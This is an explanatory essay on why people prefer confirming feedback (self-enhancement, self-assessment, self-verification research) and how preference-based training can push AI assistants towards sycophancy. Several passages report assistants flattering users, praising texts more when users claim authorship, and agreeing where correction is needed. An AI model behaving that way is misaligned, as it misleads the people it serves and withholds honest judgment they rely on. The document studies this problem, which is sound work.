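# Why people prefer confirming feedback, and what this predicts for AI assistants

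## Three kinds of confirming feedback, and how ratings shape an AI assistant

Confirming feedback is any response that praises a person, matches how she sees herself or agrees with what she believes. Psychologists have long disagreed about why people welcome it. *Do People Embrace Praise Even When They Feel Unworthy?* (Kwang and Swann, 2010) traces one answer to Gordon Allport, who wrote in 1937 that people have a vital need to view themselves positively. *The Cognitive-Affective Crossfire* (Swann, Griffin and colleagues, 1987) summarises a rival answer from Prescott Lecky's 1945 work, that people hold on to their existing self-image, flattering or not, because it lets them predict how others will treat them.

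The dispute now matters in practice. Companies train AI assistants such as ChatGPT partly on people's judgments of which response is better, so training can make the assistants give the kind of feedback people favour. In 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, withdrew a model update because it was too sycophantic. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, take this as a sign that the industry now recognises the problem.

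### A writer shows her story to an assistant

Suppose a writer doubts her talent, so she thinks her short story is weak. She also thinks editors buy stories with a twist at the end. She pastes the story into an assistant, mentions both opinions and asks for feedback.

If the assistant praises the story, the feedback is favourable but contradicts her self-view. If the assistant points to flat dialogue and a slow middle, the feedback is unfavourable but self-consistent, because it matches what she already thought of her work. If the assistant agrees with her about the twist, the feedback is belief-consistent. That agreement has no bearing on her talent, since she could hold the same theory about other people's stories. One reply can mix these properties in almost any way.

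| The assistant's reply | Favourable? | Matches her self-view? | Agrees with her theory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The story is strong. | Yes | No | Not addressed |
| The dialogue is flat and the middle drags. | No | Yes | Not addressed |
| Editors do want a twist. | Not addressed | Not addressed | Yes |
| Editors do want a twist, and yours falls flat. | No | Yes | Yes |
| Editors care little about twists, and the story is strong without one. | Yes | No | No |

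A confident writer would be a much less useful example, because praise would both please her and match her self-view, and nobody could tell which of the two she was responding to. Research faces the same difficulty, because Kwang and Swann estimate that roughly 70% of people in an ordinary sample have positive self-views. An experiment that never asks participants what they think of themselves can show that they prefer praise, but not whether they prefer it because it is praise or because it matches what they already believed.

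Establishing whether feedback matches a self-view also takes some care. Both have to concern the same quality. A writer with low general self-esteem may still be proud of her dialogue, so criticism of the dialogue would contradict her self-view. Kwang and Swann dropped studies from their main analysis because of this kind of mismatch. The feedback also has to match the self-view in degree. If a writer considers herself competent and reads that she is a genius, the feedback is favourable but doesn't match her self-view.

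Outside observers can roughly tell praise from agreement, so a chatbot can seem too agreeable to them without seeming to flatter. Rehani and colleagues had people read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rate the chatbot's behavior. The ratings fell into three related groups, which the researchers named uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (excessive flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement.

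### Liking, believing, choosing and being changed

The writer might enjoy the praise without believing it. Ashokkumar and Swann (2020), in *The Saboteur Within*, quote a participant with a negative self-view who, thinking aloud about a favourable evaluation, liked it but was "not sure that it is, ah, correct". "Preferring" feedback can mean several things, and experiments that seem to contradict each other have sometimes measured different ones.

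Swann and colleagues measured both *liking*, how the feedback feels, and *believing*, whether the person thinks it is accurate, in one experiment. Undergraduates with high or low social self-esteem read a speech aloud while an evaluator supposedly watched through a soundproof one-way mirror. Each then received a handwritten note, prepared in advance, that described them as socially confident or as lacking confidence. Participants completed a mood checklist and answered separate questions about how accurate the note was, how competent the evaluator seemed and whether the note reflected the participant or the evaluator. The researchers expected feelings to depend on how favourable the note was and belief to depend on how well it matched the participant's self-view, and on the whole they report that pattern.

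*Choosing* means asking for one kind of feedback when another is available. In older experiments, participants typically picked which evaluator to meet or which feedback to read. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) used chatbots instead. Five hundred American adults each described a personal situation they wanted advice on, talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, labelled A, B and C, and said which they would most want to keep talking to. The exact question still matters, because in the research that Kwang and Swann reviewed, making people choose between two kinds of feedback gave a different balance of motives from asking how much they wanted each.

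*Being changed* is the effect feedback has afterwards on an opinion, a decision or the next draft. An older experiment, *Self-Consistency, self-enhancement, and accuracy in reactions to feedback*, gave 172 people good or bad news about their performance on an anagram test, then measured how they evaluated themselves as well as how they felt. For the writer, the natural measure would be the revised story. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, did something similar with emails. In their study, 198 people wrote drafts unaided, got feedback from an assistant and revised, and an automated grader scored the drafts before and after revision.

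The feedback people like most is not necessarily the feedback that changes them most. In the experiments behind *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, validation explained how much people enjoyed a sycophantic chatbot, while a one-sided selection of facts explained how far it moved their attitudes. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) measured enjoyment, perceived usefulness, willingness to use the same chatbot again and the decisions themselves, across 30 kinds of decision and 1,500 participants. Its ordinary chatbot flattered people and offered 63% more arguments for their initial leaning than against it. Yet participants who talked to the chatbot ended up, on average, less committed to that leaning than participants who decided without it.

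### From ratings to an assistant

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common way of training an assistant on human judgments. Developers usually start by training a language model on examples of good answers. They then collect preference data by having workers read a request, such as the writer's message, with two or more possible responses and mark the best one.

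The developers use these records to build a reward model (Sharma and colleagues call it a preference model), a separate model that takes a request and a response and returns a score. They adjust it until the responses that people preferred tend to score higher than the ones people passed over. A later section covers the mathematics. The reward model stands in for the raters and can score far more responses than they could read. In the last stage, the assistant produces responses, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

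An assistant can learn to flatter without anyone asking for flattery. Suppose that, over thousands of messages like the writer's, raters pick the warmer of two responses slightly more often. Warmth then helps to predict their choices, so the reward model will tend to score warmer responses higher, and the assistant will tend to become warmer. If the raters also favour accurate responses, accuracy will tend to raise the score too. The assistant's behaviour depends on all the raters' preferences together, as well as on the requests used in training and other details of the procedure. A small preference for praise among raters is therefore a reason to check the finished assistant for flattery, though it may not be there.

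A rating of this sort is a *choice*, in the sense of the previous section. Liking and believing may both have influenced it, but the record doesn't show how much each mattered. Being changed by the response cannot have influenced it, because the rater picks a response before anyone has acted on it, so the rating contains no information about whether the writer's next draft was better.

The person rating a response may not be the person who wrote the request, either. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compares several collections of ratings that differ on this point. For one, the AI company Anthropic asked paid workers to choose the more helpful response as if they had written the request themselves. Another, Chatbot Arena, consists of votes by users of a public website. A paid worker who imagines being the writer knows what she typed but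 doesn't share her doubts about her talent, so he has no negative self-view at stake.

Some of the signal comes from AI rather than people. Sharma and colleagues noted in 2023 that some developers used preference judgments generated by AI. Bhattacharjee and colleagues treat automated judges, language models that grade responses against written criteria, as a possible separate source of sycophancy. A judge may apply even a harmless-sounding criterion, such as "supportive", in a way that rewards agreeing with the user over correcting her.

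### When agreement becomes sycophancy

Sycophancy is an assistant's agreement, praise or validation where the situation calls for correction or independent judgment. If the writer thinks her story is weak and she is right, agreeing with her is accurate rather than sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues likewise count only *inappropriate* agreement with a claim, a preference or a self-assessment. A measure that counted all agreement as sycophancy would give a good score to a useless assistant that disputed every correct statement.

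Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, offer a rule with three conditions, all of which must hold:

- The user gives a cue, such as an opinion, an assumption or a remark about herself.
- The response shifts towards that cue.
- The shift makes the response worse as a piece of reasoning or information, for instance by leaving a faulty premise unexamined or dropping a correction that it needed.

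Warmth, politeness and changing one's mind in response to new evidence do not satisfy the rule. A response can satisfy it without containing a false statement. For example, an assistant would meet all three conditions if it accurately praised the writer's imagery but didn't mention the hole in her plot because she sounded discouraged.

Under this rule, criticism can also be sycophantic. Suppose the story is good, but the assistant calls it weak because the writer mentioned her doubts. This is sycophancy because the assistant would have called the story good if she hadn't mentioned them. No one can see that by reading the single reply.

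Experimenters can detect confirming feedback by changing what the user says about a text while keeping the text fixed. Sharma and colleagues asked five assistants for feedback on poems, arguments and mathematical solutions, with and without an added sentence such as "I wrote the poem" or "I really dislike the poem". The feedback was frequently more positive when the user claimed to like the text or to have written it, and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it. Naveed and Fain repeated the test on a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, and used another language model to judge which of two responses was more positive. Excluding ties, a result of 50% would mean that the added sentence didn't push feedback in either direction. Adding "I wrote" produced more positive feedback in 79.5% of comparisons, while adding "I really dislike" did so in only 2.2%.

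The writer in the example says both things at once, a combination neither experiment tested. One result suggests that the dislike might have the stronger effect. When Naveed and Fain instructed the model to put accuracy ahead of agreement, the figure for "I wrote" fell to 64.4%, much closer to even, but the figure for "I really dislike" rose only to 7.1%. The instruction removed about half of the tilt towards authors and very little of the tilt against disliked texts. These percentages measure how often the tone moved but not how far, so they cannot establish which effect is stronger.

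Sycophantic agreement is easier to identify on questions of fact. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts agreement as sycophantic when the model repeats a user's false claim although it answers a neutrally worded version of the question correctly. This separates sycophancy from ignorance. Stories have no correct answer to check against, so someone has to judge what an honest reader would have said. People can apply such standards fairly consistently. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built an automated grader that matched the majority verdict of three human judges on 275 of 299 examples. But the judges were three of the paper's authors, who had discussed their disagreements before settling on final labels, so strangers might well agree less.

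### Two ways of stating the size of an effect

Much of the evidence in later sections comes as one of two numbers. One is the *correlation*, written r, which measures how closely two things go together. It runs from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect one). For example, suppose 200 people arrive at an office in the rain, half of them with umbrellas. Of the 100 without umbrellas, 65 have wet shoulders, compared with 35 of the 100 with umbrellas. The correlation between lacking an umbrella and having wet shoulders is then 0.30. Umbrellas clearly help, but many people are exceptions. Kwang and Swann converted the results of all the studies they reviewed to r, which let them compare effects on mood with effects on choice.

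The *standardized difference*, written d, is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual values spread around their average. If one bus route to work takes 30 minutes on average and another takes 34, and both have a day-to-day standard deviation of 8 minutes, d is 4 divided by 8, or 0.5. If the times follow a bell curve, an average trip on the slower route takes longer than about 69% of trips on the faster one. With a standard deviation of 2 minutes, the same gap would give a d of 2 and be much easier for commuters to notice.

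For two groups of equal size, d equals 2r divided by the square root of 1 − r². An r of 0.30 therefore corresponds to a d of about 0.63, so a d of 0.3 is a much smaller effect than an r of 0.3.

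## The wish for praise and the wish for accurate feedback

*Self-enhancement* is the motive to see oneself more favourably, or less unfavourably. Sedikides and Gregg (2008), in *Self-Enhancement*, distinguish attempts to raise one's opinion of oneself from attempts to keep it from falling, which psychologists call *self-protection*. A learner who passes her driving test and concludes that she is a natural has raised her opinion of herself. If she fails and blames the examiner's bad mood, she has protected it.

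People may want different feedback depending on whether they care more about raising their opinion of themselves or protecting it. A learner who hopes to think better of her driving may ask the examiner for comments, since they might be good, while one who is afraid of thinking worse of it may prefer to hear nothing. Sedikides and Gregg cite 1991 research by Tice in which people with high self-esteem gave priority to raising their self-opinion and people with low self-esteem to protecting it.

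People defend some parts of their self-image more than others. The psychologist William James wrote in 1890 that it mortified him when others knew more psychology than he did, but that he was content to know no Greek. *Self-Enhancement and Self-Protection* (Alicke and Sedikides, 2009) describes a stockbroker who loses his job and thinks less of himself as a stockbroker and a husband, but no less of himself as a father or a guitar player.

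Alicke and Sedikides also point out that people can serve this motive by actually improving, as the learner could by taking more lessons. They assume that people turn to excuses, flattering memories and convenient comparisons when real improvement has failed, looks unlikely or takes too much work. Psychologists disagree about these mental shortcuts, but not about whether people make real efforts to improve.

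### Inferring a motive from a bias

The best-known evidence is the *better-than-average effect*, people's tendency to rate themselves above others on desirable qualities. In a survey Cross published in 1977, 94% of university professors rated their teaching as above average. Kruger and Dunning reported in 1999 that people who scored around the 12th percentile on tests of grammar and logic placed themselves, on average, around the 62nd. Preston and Harris found in 1965 that drivers in hospital after accidents they had caused thought they drove no worse than anyone else.

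"Average" can refer to the mean or the median. Most drivers can truthfully say they have had fewer accidents than the mean if a few drivers have had a great many, but no more than half of a group can be above the median. If the professors took "average" to mean the middle of the profession, many of them must have been wrong, though the survey figure cannot show which ones.

A second body of evidence concerns how people explain their results. In a typical experiment, participants work on a task, learn that they did well or badly, and rate how much ability, effort, luck and task difficulty contributed. They tend to credit success to their own ability and effort and to blame failure on luck or a hard task, a pattern called the *self-serving bias*. Researchers have also found it when people answer in private and when the experimenter stresses honesty, which suggests that people aren't merely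 showing off.

Sedikides and Gregg warn against inferring a motive directly from such findings. They use the term self-enhancement for four things: an observed result, the mental process that produced it, a lasting trait, and an underlying motive. In their analogy, an empty plate is evidence that someone ate, but not necessarily that they were hungry, because people also eat out of politeness. An inflated self-rating could likewise come from a wish to feel superior or from an ordinary error of judgment. Nor does the absence of an inflated rating rule out the motive, since a hungry person may find no food and someone who badly wants to think well of herself may find no grounds for it.

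### Explanations that need no motive

Miller and Ross made the classic case against a motive in 1975. According to Alicke and Sedikides, Miller and Ross's most convincing argument was that people expect to succeed more often than they expect to fail, and credit expected outcomes to themselves. For example, a student who fails an exam after passing twenty has good reason to suspect that something was odd about that exam. She would suspect this even if she didn't care about her grades, but a researcher would record her explanation as self-serving.

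The better-than-average effect also has rival explanations. Kruger found in 1999 that people rate themselves above average at easy things such as riding a bicycle, but below average at hard things such as riding a unicycle. A wish to feel superior would not explain the second result. More likely, people think about how hard they would find the task and forget that others would find it just as hard. Klar and Giladi showed in 1997 that people also rate almost any individual favourably when comparing that individual with a group, so part of the effect has nothing to do with the self.

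Optimism about the future follows the same pattern. Chambers, Windschitl and Suls reported in 2003 that people think they are more likely than others to live past 70, which is common, but less likely than others to live past 100, which is rare.

Those who think a motive is involved accept much of this, but they reply that ordinary errors don't explain everything. When Alicke and colleagues asked people in 1995 to compare themselves with one specific person rather than a vague average, the better-than-average effect shrank but didn't disappear. Chambers and colleagues found that whether an event was pleasant affected people's optimism even after the researchers accounted for how common the event was. Both the self-serving bias and the better-than-average effect are also stronger for qualities that a person considers important.

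That last finding is only suggestive, because people practise what they care about and so may have better grounds to expect to do well at it. Sedikides and Gregg claim only that other factors are unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

Experiments that manipulate what people hope for give more direct evidence of the motive. In 1992 Peter Ditto and David Lopez told participants that they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* describes the procedure. Participants put a drop of saliva on a test strip and waited, but the strip was ordinary paper that never changed colour. Some had been told that a colour change would mean they were healthy, and others that it would mean they were ill, so the unchanged strip was bad news for the first group and good news for the second. Sedikides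 and Gregg summarise this research as showing that people who get bad test results think harder about them, spend longer on them, are more inclined to check them and are more sceptical of them.

Miller and Ross's objection applies here as well. Someone who feels perfectly healthy has reason to be surprised by a bad result and to check it. Ditto and other colleagues took up a version of this problem in 2003 and found that people react differently to similar results that belong to somebody else. If surprise at an unlikely diagnosis were the whole cause, people should scrutinize a stranger's bad result just as closely. The finding doesn't rule out surprise, because people know more about their own health than about a stranger's, but it makes simple surprise a much weaker explanation.

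In Ditto and Lopez's other experiment, participants judged a student by turning over cards with information about him. According to Decision Science News, those who liked him kept turning cards in search of something nice to say, and those who disliked him stopped after a few. This is evidence for the mechanism, which is that people stop looking sooner when they like the answer they have. It isn't self-enhancement, because the participants weren't judging themselves. Dawson, Gilovich and Regan say people ask "Can I believe it?" of welcome information and "Must I believe it?" of unwelcome information.

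This mechanism also has limits, because a person who asks "Must I?" will sometimes have to answer yes. *The case for motivated reasoning* (1990) proposes that wishes influence which beliefs and strategies people use when they think, and that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can construct a justification that seems reasonable. Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong led extraverts and introverts to believe that one of those two traits brings success. Participants then rated themselves higher on that trait than they otherwise would have, but introverts still described themselves largely as introverts. Similarly, people inflate themselves much more on vague qualities such as "idealistic" than on clear ones such as "punctual", because it is hard for people who keep missing trains to believe they are punctual.

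*Self-handicapping*, which Jones and Berglas described in 1978, seems the hardest behaviour to explain without a motive. Some people who doubt their ability put an obstacle in their own way before a test. A student who goes out drinking the night before an exam, for example, has an excuse if he fails and gets more credit if he passes. If he were only reasoning from past results, he would have no reason to lower his own chances. Sedikides and Gregg report that self-handicapping does preserve people's opinions of themselves but worsens their performance.

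By 1982 the argument had gone on so long that Tetlock and Levi questioned whether anyone could separate motivated from unmotivated explanations. Alicke and Sedikides think later work eased the problem by describing how wishes act through ordinary thinking, for example by making people search for longer. That seems right, but it means that a figure such as Cross's 94% may be partly due to motive and partly to ordinary error, and we can't work out the proportions from the figure alone. There is still good evidence that people's wishes contribute to these biases.

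### Whether the motive exists in every culture

Most of the early experiments used American and European participants. Heine, Lehman, Markus and Kitayama argued in 1999 that people in East Asia self-enhance less, and in some senses not at all. Sedikides and Gregg summarise the evidence for this view, which is that East Asians describe themselves more negatively, compare themselves unfavourably with others, and show a weaker or even reversed self-serving bias. Heine and colleagues also found that East Asians persist longer at a task after failing than after succeeding, the opposite of the usual North American pattern. Politeness could explain the modest self-descriptions, but it is a less natural explanation for the extra persistence.

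One reply is that the early studies asked about the wrong qualities. *Self-Enhancement and Self-Protection Motivation* (Sedikides, Skowronski and Gaertner, 2004) describes a 2003 comparison in which Americans rated themselves above average on individualistic traits, such as being original, self-reliant or a leader, while Japanese participants did so on collectivistic traits, such as being cooperative, loyal or respectful. Americans who saw themselves mainly as independent differed in the same way from those who saw themselves mainly as connected to others. Later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, by Sedikides, Gaertner and Vevea found that people in both East and West tend to rate themselves above average on the qualities that people there consider important.

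These results refute the claim that East Asians never rate themselves above average. They are weaker evidence for a universal motive, because they rely on the better-than-average effect, which has more motive-free explanations than any other effect. A Japanese participant who works at being cooperative every day may remember her own cooperative acts more easily than other people's. She would then rate herself highly whether or not she wished to feel superior.

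People's reactions to a threat would be stronger evidence, for the same reason that the saliva test is stronger evidence than a survey. Sedikides and Gregg cite a 2002 paper by Heine, Niiya and Harihara as evidence that East Asians defend themselves against threats to the ego in the same way as Westerners. The finding is more convincing because the lead researcher is one of the main sceptics. Even so, Sedikides and Gregg call for more decisive research of this kind.

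Sedikides and Gregg's other reply is much weaker. They argue that self-enhancement can be *tactical*, meaning that a person passes up praise now to earn more of it later. Modesty might be such a tactic, since other people generally dislike open boasting. East Asians could therefore have the motive even if they didn't inflate their self-ratings in any study. That may be true, but then no self-rating could count against the theory. Its supporters need separate evidence of the tactic, such as modest people who boast once they are sure that boasting won't hurt them.

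The safest conclusion is that cultures differ in how openly people inflate their merits and in which merits they inflate. It is plausible that people everywhere share a motive to do so, but the evidence for it is weaker outside the West. Much of the case for a universal motive also comes from one network of researchers reviewing its own experiments.

### The wish to know the truth about oneself

*Self-assessment* is the motive to learn the truth about oneself, whether welcome or not. Sedikides and Gregg say it appeals to people because it reduces uncertainty. The psychologist Yaacov Trope studied it by letting people choose between tasks that differed in how *diagnostic* they were. A task is diagnostic of an ability if people with high and low ability tend to get different results on it. A good intelligence test is much more diagnostic of intelligence than a tabloid crossword.

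Suppose that a person gives herself probability p of having high ability. If a fraction a of high-ability people solve a puzzle, and a fraction b of low-ability people do, then Bayes' rule gives her probability of high ability after solving it:

p × a ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

The same rule gives the probability after failing, with 1 − a in place of a and 1 − b in place of b. The table applies the rule to four invented puzzles for a person who starts at 50%.

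| Puzzle | High-ability people who solve it | Low-ability people who solve it | Her probability after solving it | Her probability after failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 60% | 50% | 55% | 44% |
| Informative either way | 90% | 20% | 82% | 11% |
| Very hard | 30% | 2% | 94% | 42% |
| Very easy | 98% | 70% | 58% | 6% |

Almost everybody fails the very hard puzzle, so solving it is excellent news and failing it is hardly bad news. Someone who wanted to think well of herself should like it and avoid the very easy puzzle, where failing is terrible news and solving it is hardly good news. Someone who wanted the truth would care only about how much she could learn, so she would have no reason to favour either puzzle.

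Trope's participants generally chose tasks as if they wanted accurate feedback. According to Sedikides and Gregg, they preferred the tasks from which they could learn the most about abilities they were unsure of, whether the task was suited to revealing success or failure. They also worked harder and longer at diagnostic tasks.

People who are already sure of their ability have little to gain from testing it, which helps to explain why uncertainty matters. Someone who is 99% sure of her ability would still be more than 92% sure after failing the "informative either way" puzzle, so even a devoted truth-seeker might not bother with it. When other experiments first made people less certain about themselves, their interest in diagnostic tasks rose.

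Sedikides and Gregg are not convinced that people want self-knowledge for its own sake. They suggest that people may look for their weaknesses so they can fix them and later enjoy a better, and better-founded, opinion of themselves. Task choices alone can't show whether people have this motive or are simply curious, because both would lead them to choose the same task. The difference matters little for predicting which feedback people ask for, because either motive will sometimes lead them to choose a test that could embarrass them.

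### Sedikides's contest between three motives

Most people don't much mind being bad at a laboratory puzzle. Sedikides (1993), in *Assessment, enhancement, and verification determinants of the self-evaluation process*, instead asked about personality traits, including some that are important to how people see themselves. He compared self-assessment and self-enhancement with *self-verification*, the motive to have firmly held self-views confirmed, which the next section covers.

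Participants imagined that they wanted to find out whether they had a certain trait, and chose questions to ask themselves. The traits were positive or negative, and central or peripheral to a person's self-image. In an example from Sedikides and colleagues, a participant testing whether she is trustworthy (positive and central) could ask whether friends and family confide their problems to her. To test whether she is unkind (negative and central), she could ask whether she would ignore a request to open a door for someone whose hands were full. The peripheral traits included being predictable ("Do I have a daily routine?") and complaining too much.

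The questions also differed in how diagnostic they were. A participant could therefore put herself through a searching examination of her kindness or an easy one, and nobody else would be grading it. In some of the research participants went on to answer their questions with yes or no. The three motives led to different predictions:

| Motive | Which questions people should choose | How they should answer |
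|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The most diagnostic ones, whether the trait is good or bad | No prediction that separates it from the others |
| Self-enhancement | Diagnostic ones for important good traits, undiagnostic ones for important bad traits | Yes to good traits, no to bad ones |
| Self-verification | More about central traits, where self-views are most certain | Confirming central traits equally, good or bad |

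Self-enhancement was the strongest motive. Participants chose more diagnostic questions when asking whether they were trustworthy than when asking whether they were unkind. Their answers also confirmed important good traits much more than important bad ones. Sedikides ranked self-verification second because people chose more questions about important traits, of which they were relatively certain, than about peripheral ones. If they had wanted only accuracy, they should have asked more about the traits they were unsure of.

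The result for question choice is the stronger of the two. A participant who was already sure of her good character would have had little to learn from searching questions about either trustworthiness or unkindness, so her certainty would not explain why she examined one more thoroughly than the other. The main weakness in this argument is that people might be more certain that they are not unkind than that they are trustworthy.

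The answers are much harder to interpret, because most participants, like the confident writer, probably already thought well of themselves. A participant who said she wouldn't ignore someone with full hands might have been flattering herself, confirming what she believed, or telling the truth. The prediction that a self-verifier would confirm good and bad traits equally makes sense only if she believes she has the bad ones. The preference for questions about central traits is also ambiguous, since people might just find those traits more interesting.

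Later experiments used feedback from outside. In a study by Sedikides and Green (2000), participants took a personality test and then read a list of things they were supposedly likely to do, such as keeping a promise to friends or lying to their parents. Other participants read the same list about someone called Chris. The researchers then unexpectedly asked everyone to recall as many items as they could. They reasoned that people who wanted the truth would dwell on worrying news about themselves and so remember it well. But participants remembered bad news about important traits less well when it was about themselves than when it was about Chris.

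Sedikides and Green later repeated the recall test with people who had described themselves in either positive or negative terms, a step missing from the yes-or-no answers. Both groups remembered the favourable behaviours better. This tests self-enhancement against self-verification more fairly, but it measures only memory. A person might forget an insult quickly and still choose to spend time with people who share her low opinion of herself. Kwang and Swann's review, covered in a later section, compares the two motives across many kinds of response.

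Sedikides and colleagues concluded in 2004 that self-enhancement is stronger than the other motives. In 2008, Sedikides and Gregg wrote that self-assessment is often stronger when people have time to think. The two statements are compatible if the situation determines which motive is strongest.

### When people prefer accuracy

Trope's experiments showed that uncertainty makes people more likely to seek accurate feedback. Uncertainty is not enough by itself, because in the 1993 research people still asked more about the traits they were sure of. The results may differ because people in the 1993 research had more to lose. An unfamiliar puzzle gives a person information about an ability she may never have thought about, while a question about unkindness might make her give up a belief she values.

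People are also more open to criticism of something they think they can change. In a 2002 study by Dauenheimer, Stahlberg, Spreeman and Sedikides, people who thought an important trait was fixed welcomed feedback about it after succeeding at displaying it, but not after failing. People who thought the trait could change welcomed feedback in both cases. Sedikides and Gregg add that when people see a trait as changeable, critical feedback upsets them less and they are more willing to accept that a failure was their own fault. The writer who doubts her talent would probably find "your dialogue is flat" easier to hear if she thought of dialogue as a skill she could learn.

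The feedback people prefer also depends on whether they have already made a decision. Gollwitzer and Kinney (1989) distinguished the period when people are weighing their options from the period after they have chosen and begun to act. People can consider both sides fairly evenly before choosing, but afterwards they tend to prefer information that flatters them and justifies the choice. For example, a writer may want to know what is wrong with her story before she sends it to a magazine, but once it is in print she may want to hear only that she was right to send it.

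Timing and changeability may not be separate conditions. Once her story is in print, she can no longer revise it, so her attitude could change because she has made her decision or because she has lost control of the story. An experimenter would need to study people who had made a decision they could still reverse to tell these explanations apart. If they remained open to criticism, that would suggest that control matters more than deciding.

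Mood and attention also have some influence. Raghunathan and Trope found in 2002 that people in a good mood take more interest in feedback about their weaknesses. In other work by Trope, people who expected criticism prepared for it by going over their past successes. Paulhus and colleagues found that distraction, by contrast, made people quicker to claim good traits and slower to deny them, relative to bad ones. People seem to reach the favourable answer first and to need effort to give a more balanced one.

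A simple way to prompt that effort is to have people write down reasons they might or might not have some quality. Sedikides, Horton and Gregg found that this made self-ratings less favourable and less certain. They attribute the change to the exercise bringing to mind faults that people usually overlook.

Finally, people may want feedback because they want to get better. Psychologists call this fourth motive *self-improvement*. Sedikides and Gregg treat it as closely related to self-assessment, since people usually have to find a weakness before they can fix it. In *Quantifying self-motives*, Gregg, Hepper and Sedikides (2011) nevertheless set out to measure the strength of all four motives separately, across five samples.

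Wanting to know how good a story is and wanting to improve it can lead a writer to make different requests. If she wants to know how good it is, an honest score out of ten from a reliable judge would satisfy her. If she wants the next draft to be better, the score is nearly useless, and she needs someone to point out that the middle drags and suggest which scene to cut. A reader who has no idea how the story compares with other people's could still give her good advice like this.

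## Why people with negative self-views may choose criticism

A writer who wants a better next draft has a practical reason to ask what is wrong with her story. According to self-verification theory, which the social psychologist William Swann set out in 1983, she may also have a reason that has nothing to do with the next draft. If she is convinced that she has little talent, she will want other people to agree with her, even if their agreement hurts. Swann's argument has four steps:

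1. Children notice how other people treat them and work out from this what they themselves are like.
2. They come to rely on these self-views to predict how others will react, to decide how to behave and to make sense of events.
3. Self-views are useful for this only if they are fairly stable, and agreement from other people helps to keep them stable.
4. People who are sure of a self-view therefore want others to confirm it, whether or not it is flattering.

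To support the second step, Ashokkumar and Swann describe a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks who lost so much of his memory that he forgot who he was and could not maintain meaningful relationships. The case suggests that people need some idea of who they are. It doesn't show that they need to keep the idea they already have, since a writer who became convinced of her talent could base her predictions on that new belief. Swann therefore has to explain what people would lose by giving up a low opinion of themselves.

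Swann and his colleagues give two reasons. The *epistemic* reason is coherence. Giesler, Josephs and Swann (1996), in *Self-Verification in Clinical Depression*, argue that feedback contradicting a self-view suggests to people that they have misjudged themselves, the most basic thing they know. A writer who has been wrong about her own talent for twenty years might wonder what else she has been wrong about. The *pragmatic* reason is getting on with other people. An editor who thinks the writer is brilliant will expect brilliant work, and she expects to disappoint him. She would find it easier to deal with an editor who expected less.

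Sometimes only one of these reasons applies. If an anonymous stranger she will never hear from again comments on her story, she has no expectations to manage, so she has no pragmatic reason to prefer a harsh comment to a kind one.

### Choosing between two evaluators

In the standard experiment, participants learn that one evaluator views them favourably and another unfavourably, then say which they would rather meet. Swann reports in *The Trouble with Change* that people preferred the evaluator whose impression matched their self-view, so those with negative self-views preferred the unfavourable one. By 1997 he counted more than a dozen replications in different laboratories, although he was an author of four of the five he cited as examples. The pattern held for men and women, and for self-views about intelligence, sociability and general worth.

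In 1992, Swann, Wenzlaff and Tafarodi tested whether people choose the critic only because both meetings sound unpleasant. They let participants choose an unrelated experiment instead of either meeting. Mildly depressed people still preferred to meet the critic, and they preferred the unrelated experiment to meeting the person who thought well of them.

Giesler and colleagues ran a version with clinically depressed people. Critics had objected that students who score high on a depression questionnaire may not have the disorder, so the researchers confirmed each case with a structured diagnostic interview. They told all 73 participants that two graduate students were writing personality reports on them, and that there was time to read only one. Everyone chose after reading the same short summaries of the two reports, one describing a well-adjusted, confident, happy person and the other an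 unhappy, unconfident person who was uncomfortable around others.

| Group | People | Chose the unfavourable report | Rated accuracy of the favourable summary (1–11) | Rated accuracy of the unfavourable summary (1–11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High self-esteem | 20 | 25% | 9.7 | 2.5 |
| Low self-esteem, not depressed | 25 | 64% | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Depressed | 28 | 82% | 5.7 | 7.9 |

Having to choose between the reports made depressed people look more averse to praise than they were. When participants rated on an 11-point scale how much they wanted to read each report, depressed people were keen to read both, giving the unfavourable one an average of 9.9 and the favourable one 7.9. Participants had also ranked five of their own qualities by how much they wanted feedback on them. Depressed people, like everyone else, tended to put their better qualities ahead of their worse ones, but only 36% put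 their best quality first, compared with 58% of people with high self-esteem.

People usually chose the summary they thought was more accurate. In the group with low self-esteem but no depression, 11 people thought the unfavourable summary was more accurate, and all 11 chose it. Another 11 thought the favourable summary was more accurate, and 8 of them chose it.

Swann's theory predicts this choice, but people who just wanted accurate feedback could make it too. The unfavourable summary described an unhappy person, and Giesler and colleagues acknowledge that depressed participants may have found it more accurate because it did describe them better. Similarly, if the story in the running example really were weak, the writer could prefer the critic's report just because she wanted a correct one.

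Two other experiments from 1992, which Giesler and colleagues summarise, offer some evidence of a further motive. In one, criticism upset people with negative self-views and praise pleased them, but they still asked for more unfavourable feedback when they could choose. In the other, mildly depressed people asked about their weaknesses more often after praise than after criticism. Swann would say that the praise had unsettled them and they wanted to restore their usual view of themselves. But those who had just been criticised may have asked less often because they had less left to learn about their faults.

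### What people do when they have no time to think

In 1992, Swann, Stein-Seroussi and Giesler asked participants to think aloud into a tape recorder while they chose an evaluator. The participant mentioned earlier, who liked a favourable evaluation but doubted it was correct, chose the critic, who "seems to know more about me". Swann takes such remarks as evidence that people with negative self-views are torn between the favourable evaluator and the critic. He distinguishes this from masochism because a masochist would enjoy the criticism.

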